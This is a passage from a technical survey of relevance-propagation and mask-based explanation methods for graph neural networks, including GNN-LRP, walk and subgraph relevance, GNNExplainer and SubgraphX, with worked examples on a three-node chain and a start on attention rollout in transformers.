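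A first-order analysis considers one edge at a time, so it can't isolate a term such as 3pq, which needs both edges. A Taylor expansion of order T can. It gives one term for each bag of T edges, where a bag is a collection in which order doesn't matter and an edge can occur more than once. The relevance of a bag 𝓑 containing the edges E₁, …, E_T is

R_𝓑 = (1/α_𝓑!) · ∂ᵀf/(∂λ_E₁ … ∂λ_E_T) · λ_E₁ · … · λ_E_T

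Here λ_E is the strength of edge E, and α_𝓑! is the product of the factorials of the number of times each edge occurs, which corrects for repeated edges. For the bag {A–B, B–C}, the second derivative is 3 and no edge repeats, so the relevance is 3. For {A–B, A–B}, the second derivative of p² is 2, and dividing by 2! gives a relevance of 1.

A Taylor expansion also needs a reference point, and it normally has terms of other orders. Schnake and colleagues use s·Λ as the reference point, which is the whole graph scaled by a positive number s, and let s shrink towards zero. All terms of other orders then vanish if the combine and readout functions meet two conditions:

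- They are piecewise linear, meaning that they consist of linear pieces, as ReLU does. Within one piece, the output is a polynomial of degree T in the edges, so all derivatives of higher order are zero.
- They are positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying their input by a positive number multiplies their output by the same number. The whole network then satisfies f(s·Λ) = sᵀ·f(Λ), so every term has exactly T factors, and derivatives of lower order shrink to zero along with s.

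The second condition also keeps the reference point in the same linear region as the input, since scaling the graph by a positive number can't switch a neuron on or off. This avoids the main fault that Sixt and Landgraf found in deep Taylor decomposition, where root points could fall in a different region.

The argument fails when the network has biases. If every first-layer neuron in the chain has a bias of −0.5, the values after layer 1 become 0.5, 2.5 and 1.5, and the output falls to 11.5. The second-order terms still add up to 15. The difference of −3.5 belongs to first-order terms, because a bias enters after the first layer and crosses only one more set of edges. The reference point fails too, because at s = 0.1 all three first-layer neurons are off, and an expansion from there would give an output of 0 with no slope. Schnake and colleagues allowed only zero or negative biases in the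 networks they trained on synthetic graphs, to avoid factors that no input could explain, but the example shows that the theorem can fail even with negative biases.

### From bags to walks

The bag {A–B, B–C} has a relevance of 3 and contains two walks. A–B–C has a relevance of 1, and C–B–A has a relevance of 2. The bag {A–A, A–B} also contains two walks, A–A–B, where information moves from A to B in the second layer, and B–A–A, where it moves from B to A in the first. Scoring each walk distinguishes these cases, and the sum of the scores in a bag is the bag's relevance.

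Walks are also easier to compute. Derivatives of order T take a lot of computation in a large network, but they become simple if each layer gets its own copy of Λ with the same values. Within one piece, the output is linear in each copy. A derivative of order T then becomes a chain of T first-order derivatives, each taken in a different layer.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) shows why each layer needs its own copy of an edge. In the chain, the gradient gives the shared edge A–B a score of 7, but removing the edge lowers the output by only 6, because the walk A–B–A crosses the edge twice and the gradient counts it twice. With separate copies, A–B scores 3 in the first layer and 4 in the second, and removing either copy alone lowers the output by exactly its score. The paper proves that this agreement holds for every linear GNN. In a ReLU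 network, removing an edge can switch neurons on or off, and the paper recovers the additive result only on average, by assuming that all neurons switch on independently with the same probability, which is unlikely in trained networks.

### GNN-GI

The first of Schnake and colleagues' two algorithms, GNN-GI, applies gradient × input repeatedly. Let K, L and M be the last three nodes of a walk, and let λ* be an entry in one layer's own copy of Λ. The algorithm first attributes the output to the last edge:

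R_LM = (∂f/∂λ*_LM)·λ*_LM

This score depends on L's features in the layer below, which depend in turn on the edge from K to L. The algorithm therefore treats the score as a new function to explain:

R_KLM = (∂R_LM/∂λ*_KL)·λ*_KL

The propagation continues in this way down to the first layer. For a walk followed neuron by neuron, the result is the product of the local derivatives along the walk, multiplied by the starting feature. He and colleagues point out that another method, GOAt, uses the same products. GOAt expands a GNN into a sum in which each term is a product of weights, edges, activation patterns and one input feature. It then divides each term equally among its factors.

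Like gradient × input, GNN-GI produces scores that don't add up to the output when neurons have biases and that become noisy in deep networks. Schnake and colleagues therefore kept the nested steps but replaced gradient × input with LRP in each one.

### The GNN-LRP rule

*Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (Esders, Schnake et al., 2025) describes how GNN-LRP differs from ordinary LRP. In ordinary LRP, a neuron adds up the messages it receives from everything above it. GNN-LRP leaves out the sum over nodes, so each message can be traced back through the nodes it has passed through.

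For a graph convolutional network, the rule is

R_jKL… = Σ_{k in K} [λ_JK·h_j·ŵ_jk / Σ_{J′} Σ_{j′ in J′} λ_J′K·h_j′·ŵ_j′k]·R_kL…

Capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for neurons within them:

- J is the node that the walk visits in the lower layer, and j is one of its neurons.
- K is the next node on the walk, k is one of its neurons, and L… are the nodes that follow.
- λ_JK is the entry of Λ that connects J to K.
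- h_j is the activation of neuron j.
- ŵ_jk is the weight from j to k with extra emphasis on positive values, w_jk + γ·max(0, w_jk), as in LRP-γ.
- R_kL… is the relevance that has already reached neuron k along the later part of the walk.

The denominator sums over every neuron in every node J′ that feeds K, so the shares add up to 1. The outer sum covers only the neurons in K. Once propagation reaches the first node, adding up its neurons' scores gives the relevance of the walk.

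In the chain, every node has one neuron and no weight is negative, so γ makes no difference. The walk A–B–C works out as follows:

1. C's final value of 5 adds 5 to the output, so C starts with a relevance of 5.
2. That value consists of 3 from B and 2 from C itself. The walk goes to B, which gets 5·(3/5) = 3.
3. B's value of 3 after the first layer consists of 1 from A, 0 from B and 2 from C. The walk goes to A, which gets 3·(1/3) = 1.

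The other walks that end at C are C–B–C and C–C–C, with a relevance of 2 each, and B–B–C and B–C–C, with 0 each. With A–B–C included, their relevance adds up to C's total of 5.

When nodes have several neurons, each step carries a list of scores. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, write the step as a matrix multiplication, with a separate matrix for every pair of nodes in neighbouring layers. In their illustration, nodes have one neuron in the first layer, two in the middle and one in the last, so one walk through three nodes contains two walks through individual neurons. The scores of those neurons must stay separate until the propagation reaches the input layer. Schnake and colleagues considered a rule that adds up J's neurons before applying γ, but the result no longer has the form required by their justification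 for the next step.

That justification is weaker than the one for GNN-GI. The Taylor argument is exact but covers only γ = 0. For larger values, Schnake and colleagues use deep Taylor decomposition. They assume that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a nearly constant factor, and show that the rule produces scores of the same form one layer down. Sixt and Landgraf's objection to this premise applies here too. The walk scores still add up to the output, because the shares at every step add up to 1, but no one has proved that a single walk's score corresponds to a particular term of the function. Schnake and colleagues say that GNN-LRP has no particular analytical form. The case for a positive γ is therefore empirical. In their removal tests, GNN-LRP did better than GNN-GI on every network except SchNet, where the two methods coincide.

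A large γ can cause a loss of sensitivity to the upper layers. This loss should matter less in a GNN with two or three layers, though the derivation does not rule it out.

### Graph isomorphism and spectral networks

A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the features of a node's neighbours and then passes the total through a small multilayer network. GNN-LRP works through these two steps in reverse order. Ordinary LRP takes the relevance back through the small network to the totals. The relevance of each total then goes to the neighbours in proportion to λ_JK·h_j. The GIN sums each feature separately, so relevance for the third feature of node K's total goes only to the third feature of each neighbour.

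Spectral networks use several matrices Λ_s per layer, each with its own weights. The propagation rule for these networks sums a neuron's contributions through all the matrices before computing the shares, and applies the extra emphasis to the product of edge and weight instead of the weight alone. Schnake and colleagues tested such a network with matrices that included the square of the adjacency matrix. In the chain, the square connects A directly to C. A single step of a walk can therefore cross two edges of the input graph, which matters when interpreting the walk as a route.

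### Computing a walk with automatic differentiation

Deep learning software already computes gradients automatically, and Schnake and colleagues use this to avoid programming the rule separately. They rewrite each layer so that its values stay the same but its derivatives follow the LRP rule:

- P = Z·Ŵ
- Q = P ⊙ [ReLU(Z·W)/P]_const
- H = Q ⊙ M + [Q]_const ⊙ (1 − M)

Z contains the sums over neighbours, W the ordinary weights and Ŵ the weights with extra emphasis on positive values. ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and the software treats the bracket marked "const" as a fixed number when it computes derivatives.

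P cancels in the second line, so Q has the layer's normal values. But the derivative passes only through the P outside the bracket, which produces the LRP shares. If γ is 0, the bracket is 1 for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones, which gives the ordinary gradient and therefore GNN-GI.

The third line selects the walk with a mask M, which in each layer is 1 for the node the walk visits and 0 for all others. The other nodes keep their values, so the prediction doesn't change, but no derivative passes through them. For A–B–C, the masks select B in the first layer and C in the second. The derivative of the output with respect to A's starting feature is then 1, and multiplying it by the feature gives the walk's score of 1. Leaving out the mask in one layer adds up the scores of the walks through all nodes in that layer.

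### What walk scores add

Walk scores can show that information from one node both raises and lowers the output. Suppose the readout in the chain subtracts C's final value instead of adding it. The output becomes 4 + 6 − 5 = 5, and the node scores are 3 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. C's score is small because the contributions of its walks partly cancel. Three walks from C end at A or B and add 6 in total, while two end at C and subtract 4 in total.

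Adding up the scores of the walks that start at each node recovers the ordinary node scores, which are 5, 0 and 10 in the original chain. Schnake and colleagues show that the same is true for GNN-LRP and GNN-GI generally. A user can also group the walks by their middle node, by the number of different nodes they visit, or by larger structures such as cycles.

Schnake and colleagues explained a trained two-layer GIN's prediction for one of the synthetic graphs, which have 20 nodes and differ only in their connections. This single graph, chosen as an illustration, had one heavily connected node. Walks that stayed at this node or passed through it contributed most to the prediction, while walks among the sparsely connected nodes contributed little or counted slightly against it. Node scores also identified important nodes, but did not show how much each walk contributed.

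Another way to measure an interaction is to change one part of the input and see how another part responds. Esders and colleagues explain that this is difficult in molecules because moving one atom to test its effect on a second also changes its distance to all the others, so the cause of any response remains unclear. The altered molecule may also be unlike anything in the training data. GNN-LRP avoids both problems because it calculates the interaction from the model's computation on the original molecule. However, its score depends on the propagation rule, whereas a change in output is observed directly from the model.

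### Cost

The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. The three-node chain has 17 walks with two layers, 41 with three and 19,601 with ten. The basic method needs a separate forward and backward pass for each walk.

Xiong and colleagues measured the time needed to add up the scores of all the walks within a set of five nodes. It took 0.22 seconds with three layers, 6.07 seconds with five and 142 seconds with seven. Every two extra layers multiplied the time by roughly 25, the square of the number of nodes. Their own algorithm computes such sums without listing the walks, but the length of a complete list still grows exponentially with the number of layers, however fast each walk is scored.

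Schnake and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the computation. On a pixel lattice, one pass can handle several walks at once if their nodes have no neighbours in common in the layer below. The search can also drop a partial walk once its relevance falls below a threshold. This is risky when relevance can be positive or negative, because a partial walk's relevance is the sum over all the ways of extending it downward, and large positive and negative walks can cancel to a sum near zero.

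### Layers without a natural rule

GNN-LRP needs a rule for every operation between the input and the output, but some operations, such as max pooling, have no obvious rule. Max pooling passes on only the largest of its inputs. Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a network to predict which people in a group would catch a disease. When a person had two sick contacts, LRP assigned all the relevance to one of them, because max pooling had discarded the other. A smooth approximation to the maximum spreads relevance over both, but when there are many inputs, unimportant ones also receive some. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggested searching for the inputs that would have led to a similar prediction if max pooling had selected them, and sharing the relevance among those.

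A different problem arises when SchNet predicts a molecule's dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is distributed, because the last step computes the length of a vector. Length is positively homogeneous but not piecewise linear, so the Taylor argument doesn't apply. Schnake and colleagues replaced this step with a projection onto the predicted direction, which they held fixed. For the vector (3, 4), the length is 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the projection is 0.6·3 + 0.8·4, which is also 5. The prediction stays the same and the last step becomes linear, but the explanation no longer covers how the network determined the direction.

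SchNet also lacks the layer structure that LRP-γ needs, so Schnake and colleagues had to use LRP-0 throughout. As a result, GNN-LRP and GNN-GI coincide on SchNet, and GNN-LRP lacks its usual protection against noisy gradients.

Smooth activation functions weaken conservation. Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, extended GNN-LRP to PaiNN and SO3Net, two networks that predict the energy of groups of particles. Both use SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The derivation is exact for ReLU but only a first-order approximation for SiLU, so the walk scores don't add up to the predicted energy, and Bonneau and colleagues don't give them units of energy. Esders and colleagues, who also studied PaiNN, present conservation as a general property of GNN-LRP. That claim is too broad if it is meant to cover models with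 smooth activations.

Networks for graphs that change over time often contain gates, as LSTMs do. Xie, Liu and Shen (2022), in *Explaining Dynamic Graph Neural Networks via Relevance Back-propagation*, studied a network whose gate mixes a node's old state with a new candidate state. If the old state is 4, the candidate is 8 and the gate gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the result is 3 + 2 = 5. Xie and colleagues treat the gate as a constant and divide the relevance between the two states in the ratio 3 to 2, so the gate itself receives no relevance, even though it sets the weights. Some of the candidate's share then goes to biases. They use absolute values to score each node at each time step, so the final scores don't show walks or signs. Attention and layer normalisation, which are standard in transformers, also need special rules because both break conservation (*Playing the network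 backward*, 2026).

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) assigns rules to basic operations in the computation graph, such as addition, so that any network built from those operations can be handled without designing new rules for its architecture. Its rule for addition divides relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two inputs. If the inputs are 3 and −1 and their sum has a relevance of 2, they get 1.5 and 0.5, whereas LRP-0 would give them 3 and −1. The paper's rule never produces very large shares of opposite sign, but it gives a positive score to the input that lowered the sum.

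## Relevance of subgraphs, the search for strong walks, and learned masks

Even a small network has too many walks to read, and people often want to know about a group of nodes, such as a functional group in a molecule. Two algorithms from 2022 and 2023 make walk scores practical on larger graphs because they don't list every walk. One adds up the relevance of all the walks inside a group, and the other searches for the strongest walks. Competing methods ignore walks and learn which edges are unnecessary for a prediction.

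### Relevance within a set of nodes

Schnake and colleagues defined the relevance of a subgraph S as the sum of the relevance of all walks that stay inside S:

R_S = Σ_{W inside S} R_W

In the chain A–B–C, which had an output of 15, only the walk A–A–A stays inside {A}, so {A} scores 1. {B} scores 0 because B's starting feature is 0. {A, B} contains four walks that start at A and contribute 1 each, so it scores 4. Subtracting the scores of {A} and {B} leaves 3 units that belong to the pair jointly, from the walks A–A–B, A–B–A and A–B–B, which include both nodes.

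Xiong and colleagues extend this subtraction to larger sets and use it to separate the joint effects of different kinds of atoms in a mutagenic molecule. For three nodes, they subtract the scores of the three pairs from the score of the whole set, then add back the scores of the single nodes, which have each been subtracted twice. In the chain this gives 15 − 4 − 8 − 3 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, the relevance of the two walks that visit all three nodes, A–B–C and C–B–A.

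| Set of nodes | Relevance | Part that needs every node in the set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| A, B | 4 | 3 |
| B, C | 8 | 6 |
| A, C | 3 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 15 | 3 |

The last column adds up to 15, so it divides the whole output among single nodes, pairs and the triple.

If we delete C and run the network on A and B alone, the output is 4, the same as the relevance of {A, B}. They match because ReLU never changes a value in the chain, so each walk contributes the same amount whatever else is in the graph. This no longer holds when deleting a node switches a neuron on or off. Suppose C starts with −2 instead of 2. B's total in the first layer is then 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, which ReLU replaces with 0, and the network's output on the full graph is 2. Under LRP-0, {A, B} also scores 2, from the walks A–A–A and A–A–B. But without C, B's neuron would switch on and the output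 would be 4. Subgraph relevance uses the activations from the full graph, so it describes what A and B contributed to this prediction and can differ from what the network would predict from A and B alone.

### One backward pass

The relevance of a walk through individual neurons is the relevance of the neuron at the top multiplied by one share for each layer on the way down, and each share depends only on the two neurons that the step connects. Xiong and colleagues point out that the probability of a path has the same form in a Markov chain, where a particle moves in steps and the probability of its next position depends only on where it is now. If we picture relevance as a particle that starts in the top layer and moves down, the relevance of S corresponds to the probability that the particle never leaves S. Shares can be negative, unlike probabilities, but the same algebra applies.

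This matters because there is a standard way of adding up such products, called sum-product message passing. It relies on the fact that ab + ac = a(b + c). Instead of multiplying out every walk and adding the results at the end, the algorithm adds at each layer and carries only the totals down. For {A, B} in the original chain, it works as follows:

1. The final values of A, B and C are 4, 6 and 5. The algorithm keeps A's 4 and B's 6 and drops C's 5.
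2. A's 4 consists of 1 from A and 3 from B. B's 6 consists of 1 from A, 3 from B and 2 from C. Dropping C's part leaves 2 for A and 6 for B.
3. A's 2 comes entirely from A's starting feature. B's value of 3 after the first layer came one third from A and two thirds from C, so 2 of B's 6 units go to A and the algorithm drops the other 4. The total is 2 + 2 = 4.

The amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of layers. The automatic differentiation method for single walks can be adapted by leaving the mask open for every node of S in every layer. For sets of five nodes, Xiong and colleagues measured 4.2 milliseconds with three layers and 9.8 with seven, where adding up the walks one by one had taken 142 seconds. On sentence graphs, the time fell from 316 seconds to 0.03. On graphs of Reddit discussions, with about 430 nodes on average, the old method failed and the new one took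 0.2 seconds. Both methods compute the same sum, so no accuracy is lost.

### Counting walks that leave the set

B has a relevance of 0 by itself, although deleting it would lower the output from 15 to 3. Xiong and colleagues argue that the network should make almost the same prediction from an important subgraph alone as from the whole graph, and that removing the subgraph should change the prediction drastically. The original definition addresses only the first condition.

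Their generalized version also counts walks that go partly outside S, but multiplies a walk's relevance by a factor α, between 0 and 1, for each of its nodes outside S. Walks that never touch S don't count. With α = 0 this is the original definition, and with α = 1 every walk that touches S counts in full. The score of {B} rises from 0 at α = 0 to 3.75 at α = 0.5 and 12 at α = 1. Removing B would also lower the output by exactly 12. Two backward passes are enough to compute the generalized score.

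The evidence that this improves explanations is modest. On BA-2motif, a set of artificial 25-node graphs that each contain one of two five-node patterns, values of α near 0 picked out the pattern best. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the remaining nodes being random. They also ranked the nodes of molecules and of movie-review sentences, and recorded how the prediction changed as they added or removed nodes in that order. Some values of α above 0 gave better rankings than α = 0, but Xiong and colleagues show the gain only as curves, without a figure for its size.

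With the best α for each method, Xiong and colleagues' method beat GNNExplainer and two gradient-based methods in six of eight comparisons. This result is probably optimistic, because a user would not know the best α in advance and they leave a procedure for choosing it to future work.

### Searching for the strongest walks

*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* addresses the other problem, finding the few walks with the most relevance. For walks through individual neurons, relevance is again a product, so the algorithm can go down the layers and record only the best route from the top to each neuron. It can discard the worse routes to the same neuron because everything further down multiplies them all by the same numbers. This method is called max-product message passing.

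Negative shares complicate this because two of them multiply to a positive number, so the route with the most negative product so far may end up with the largest positive one. The algorithm therefore finds the products with the largest absolute values, lists as many as it needs, and discards the negative ones. To find the second-strongest walk, it groups the remaining walks by the layer where they first differ from the strongest, then compares the best walk in each group. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* reports that, in a test on two BA-2motif graphs, the search found the top 100 walks in 3.4 seconds, while checking every walk took over three hours and confirmed the ranking. In one of the graphs, the relevance of the 54 strongest walks differed by less than one part in a million, so calling any one of them "the most relevant walk" would be nearly arbitrary.

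Users usually want walks through nodes, such as atoms or words, and these are harder to find. The relevance of a walk through nodes is the sum over all the neuron routes it contains, so many weak routes can together outweigh one strong one. The maximum also can no longer be found one layer at a time, because a partial walk reaches a node with a separate amount of relevance for each of the node's neurons, and the walk's final relevance depends on how the layers below propagate those amounts.

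AMP-ave, the paper's approximate method, passes on the relevance of every neuron, but uses the sum over each node's neurons to decide which partial walk to keep there. This would be exact if all the neurons of a node passed relevance down in the same way. On four datasets, the average cosine similarity between each neuron's shares and the mean for its node was above 0.8. AMP-ave found most of the strongest walks when γ was at least 0.2 in every layer, or fell from 3 to 0 through the layers, but its accuracy was low for LRP-0. These checks used only ten correctly classified graphs from each dataset because finding the true ranking is slow.

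The paper's largest test is a simulated epidemic in a population of 1,000. At the start 2% of people are infected, and at each of four steps every carrier has a 60% chance of infecting each contact. A four-layer GNN trained to predict who would be infected at the end reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for a predictor that used the simulation's rules. For 94.22% of the infections tested, AMP-ave's top five walks included the actual chain of infection. The table gives computation times per explanation.

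| Method | BA-2motif (25 nodes) | Infection (1,000 nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, strongest walk | 0.003 s | 0.14 s |
| AMP-ave, strongest 1,000 walks | 2.6 s | 86 s |
| GNNExplainer, scores for edges only | 0.37 s | 61 s |
| Scoring every walk | 15.9 s | more than 10¹¹ s |

The last figure is an estimate, and amounts to over 3,000 years.

### Is an exact search possible?

He and colleagues state a theorem that contradicts this account. They say an algorithm can find the most relevant walk through nodes exactly, in about the same time as AMP-ave. They tested it on a different version of the Infection task, in which a four-layer GNN predicts how many steps separate a person from the nearest infected one. For people with only one shortest path to an infected person, their algorithm recovered 99.07% of the true paths, while AMP-ave recovered 91.12%. Both took about 8 seconds.

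The proof treats the task as a search for the best path in a directed acyclic graph. The standard algorithm keeps only the best path to each node, which is safe if a path's score is a single number. Here, however, each partial walk carries one number per neuron. The algorithm by He et al. keeps all of these numbers for the partial walk it selects, but selects that walk by their sum.

The algorithm can miss the strongest walk. Suppose two partial walks reach node X, one from P with neuron relevances (1, 0) and one from Q with (0, 0.9). The algorithm keeps the one from P, because 1 is more than 0.9. Suppose also that X sums the activations of two neighbours in the layer below, Y with (1, 1) and Z with (1, 0), neuron by neuron. Half the relevance of X's first neuron then goes to Y and half to Z, while all the relevance of its second neuron goes to Y. The walks Y–X–P and Z–X–P score 0.5 each.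 The walk Y–X–Q would have scored 0.9, but the algorithm has already discarded the partial walk from Q.

So the theorem is false as stated, and *Relevant Walk Search* is right that the maximum does not split by layer. An exact search would have to keep both partial walks at X, since neither has more relevance in every neuron, and the number of walks to keep could grow with every layer. He and colleagues are still right that a search only needs to examine pairs of nodes that share an edge, which saves a lot of time on sparse graphs. The Infection graphs in *Relevant Walk Search* had about 4,000 edges but a million possible pairs of nodes.

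The gap between 99.07% and 91.12% is hard to explain, because AMP-ave, as its inventors define it, selects partial walks by the same sum. He and colleagues describe it as averaging over each node's neurons, so their implementation may have lost detail that the original keeps. They also ran the comparison with gradients, which correspond to LRP-0, the setting where AMP-ave is least accurate. The test measures agreement with the path of infection, not with the strongest walk found by exhaustive search, so it can't show that either method is exact.

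### Learning a mask

Mask explainers test changes to the input graph. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives each edge an adjustable strength between 0 and 1 and runs the trained network on the weakened graph. Gradient descent adjusts the strengths to make the network's original prediction as probable as possible, while two penalties discourage a high total strength and push each strength towards 0 or 1. Removing the edges below a threshold then leaves a small subgraph as the explanation. A second mask can select node features in a similar way.

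Ying and colleagues derive this from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the subgraph reduces uncertainty about the prediction:

MI = H(Y) − H(Y | subgraph)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the network is already trained, so maximizing the mutual information means making the network as certain as possible on the subgraph. There are exponentially many subgraphs, so the method uses fractional edges. The derivation also requires the network to be convex in the edge strengths. The paper acknowledges that neural networks are not convex, and relies on its finding that the method often reaches good explanations anyway.

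GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which instead trains one small network to produce the masks. For each edge, this network takes the features the GNN computed for the two end nodes and returns the probability of keeping the edge. If the GNN classifies single nodes, the network also takes the features of the node being classified, because an edge may matter for one node but not another. During training, PGExplainer draws random edge strengths that are close to 0 or 1 but still vary smoothly, so that gradient descent works. Because it learns from many predictions together, it can explain new ones without retraining. However, it chooses each edge independently, so the probabilities can't represent that two edges matter only in combination.

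Both methods use the same mask in every layer of the GNN. GraphMask, which *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes alongside them, instead masks the messages passed between nodes, and can drop an edge in one layer while keeping it in another. This makes it more similar to walks, which also specify an edge for each layer.

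GNNExplainer's mask picks out a set of edges that is enough to support the prediction. Unlike relevance scores, the mask's edge strengths are not shares of the output. Suppose the output of 15 in the original chain is the evidence for a class. Strengthening any edge raises this output, so without penalties the best mask keeps every edge at full strength. GNNExplainer therefore drops edges here only because of the penalties, and the number it drops depends on how heavily the user weights them.

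### What GNNExplainer drops

He and colleagues show that GNNExplainer's mask often records only the sign of each edge's gradient, which is much simpler than the method's derivation suggests. If strengthening an edge raises the predicted class's score whatever the edge's current strength, the mutual information is highest when the edge is set to 1, and if strengthening it always lowers the score, the best value is 0. For a GNN with a single linear layer, they prove that the best subgraph consists of exactly the edges with positive contributions.

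In their Negative Evidence experiment, each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey. A one-layer linear GNN learned to tell with perfect accuracy whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. When the GNN predicts "red", GNNExplainer keeps the edges to red neighbours and sets the edges to blue ones to 0. Its size penalty also pushes the edges to grey neighbours to 0. The explanation therefore gives the same value to a blue neighbour, which counted against the prediction, as to a grey one, which had no effect. A simple mask that keeps every edge with a gradient above 0.001 closely matched GNNExplainer's mask, with a cosine similarity of 0.998.

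He and colleagues recovered the missing evidence by running GNNExplainer again with "blue" as the target class and subtracting the second mask from the first. The difference had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. But the raw gradients take a single backward pass to compute, so it is hard to see what the optimization adds in this case.

Deeper networks follow the pattern less closely. On He and colleagues' Infection task, the similarity between GNNExplainer's masks and the signs of the gradients was 0.85. They also measured how often an edge's gradient changes sign as its strength goes from 1 to 0. This happened to only a small percentage of edges in GNNs that classify nodes, but to almost all edges in GNNs that classify whole graphs, so the condition behind the result fails for graph classifiers. The masks still resembled the gradient signs, which He and colleagues explain by the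 direction of most of the changes and by the penalties. Masks for trained networks therefore tend to follow the gradient signs, but the strict result covers only simple networks.

Gradients have a firmer link with removing edges. In linear GNNs, where each layer has its own copy of every edge, the exact match between the two also holds when several edges are removed from one layer. In the chain, the first-layer copies of A–B and B–C score 3 and 6, and removing both lowers the output by exactly 9. On the Infection task, gradients and removal gave very similar scores in every layer, even though that network contains ReLUs. EiG-Search, a 2024 method, is even closer to removal. Its edge score in the usual form, as He and colleagues show, is the drop in output when the edge is removed.

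### SubgraphX

The edges that a mask keeps may be scattered across the graph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) argues that connected subgraphs are easier to understand, and its method, SubgraphX, searches for them directly. SubgraphX starts with the whole graph and prunes it step by step until what remains is small enough. There are too many ways to prune the graph to try them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which prunes the graph many times and gradually favors the choices that have led to high scores.

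SubgraphX scores a candidate subgraph by its Shapley value. It treats the subgraph as one player in a game and each nearby node as another, and averages how much the output changes when the subgraph joins different groups of the other players. To save time, Yuan and colleagues leave out nodes more than L edges from the subgraph, where L is the number of GNN layers, and estimate the average from a random sample of groups.

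In the chain, the only player other than {A, B} is C. If absent nodes are deleted from the graph, {A, B} adds 4 to the output when it joins an empty graph and 15 − 2 = 13 when it joins C. Subgraph relevance is 4, Xiong and colleagues' generalized score with α = 1 is 13, and the Shapley value is the average of the two, 8.5. Subgraph relevance includes none of the 9 units that {A, B} produces together with C, the Shapley value includes half of them, and the generalized score includes them all.

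With ReLU, the methods can differ in more than how they divide joint contributions. In the version of the chain where C starts with −2, C switches off B's neuron in the first layer, which lowers the output from 4 to 2. LRP-0 gives C a relevance of 0 because no relevance passes through a neuron that is off. The Shapley values are 3 for {A, B} and −1 for C, so they reflect that C lowered the output. SubgraphX can detect such effects because it runs the network on altered graphs, but it needs many runs for each explanation.

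## Relevance through attention in transformers

A GNN receives its graph along with the data, whereas a transformer computes the connections between its tokens separately for each input. Tokens are words or parts of words in a text, or small patches of an image. In every layer, the transformer computes new attention weights, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. These weights can be badly misleading when read as an explanation of the prediction. Propagating relevance through the whole network works better, although the usual propagation rules fail for several transformer operations, and researchers have fixed this in different ways.

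### Edges computed from the input

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from each token's current features: a query, a key and a value. The score s_ji between tokens j and i is the dot product of j's query and i's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns j's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output for j is the weighted sum of the values:

- A_ji = exp(s_ji) / Σ_k exp(s_jk)
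- o_j = Σ_i A_ji·v_i

The matrix A plays the same role as Λ in a GNN, with tokens as nodes and A_ji as the strength of the edge from i to j. Unlike Λ, which stays the same in every round, A changes between layers and inputs. Each layer also has several heads with their own queries, keys and values, so it contains several graphs.

After attention, a skip connection adds back each token's previous features, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Layer normalisation keeps the features on a common scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

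### Attention rollout

In 2020, Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which combines the attention graphs of all the layers. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix, mixes that matrix equally with the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the results:

rollout = ½(A_L + I) · … · ½(A₁ + I)

Here is a calculation with two tokens and two layers:

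| Layer and receiving token | Attention to tokens 1 and 2 | After mixing with I |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, token 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Layer 1, token 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Layer 2, token 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Layer 2, token 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 |

Token 2's influence on the final state of token 1 is 0.6·0.2 + 0.4·0.9 = 0.48. Each term is the contribution of one walk. In the first walk (0.12), information moves from token 2 to token 1 in layer 1 and stays there in layer 2. In the second (0.36), it stays at token 2 in layer 1 and moves to token 1 in layer 2. The other 0.52 comes from token 1 itself.

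### What attention weights leave out

Rollout treats the attention weight as the amount of information that passes between two tokens, but a token receives the weight times the value. Suppose a token attends to one word with weight 0.9 and value 0.1, and to another with weight 0.1 and value −5. Their contributions are 0.09 and −0.5, so the word with less attention has a much larger effect. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that this effect is negative.

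Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, point out that rollout also ignores the feed-forward layers, where other researchers have located much of a language model's factual knowledge. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, add that rollout produces the same map for every class because its calculation doesn't depend on the output being explained. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also criticizes rollout for assuming that information flows linearly from layer to layer.

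These omissions affect how well rollout ranks the parts of an input. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) added the parts in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the correct class. For a transformer that classifies handwritten digits split into patches, the area under this curve was 0.358 for rollout, barely above the 0.324 for a random order, and 0.942 for gradient × input. Removing patches in rollout's order, lowest scores first, changed the output more than removing them at random. Rollout did better on film reviews, where the area under the first curve was 0.738 against 0.673 for a random order, but gradient × input reached 0.920.

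### Where the ordinary rules break

Gradient × input conserves relevance in a ReLU network without biases because doubling the input doubles the output. Several operations in a transformer don't scale this way.

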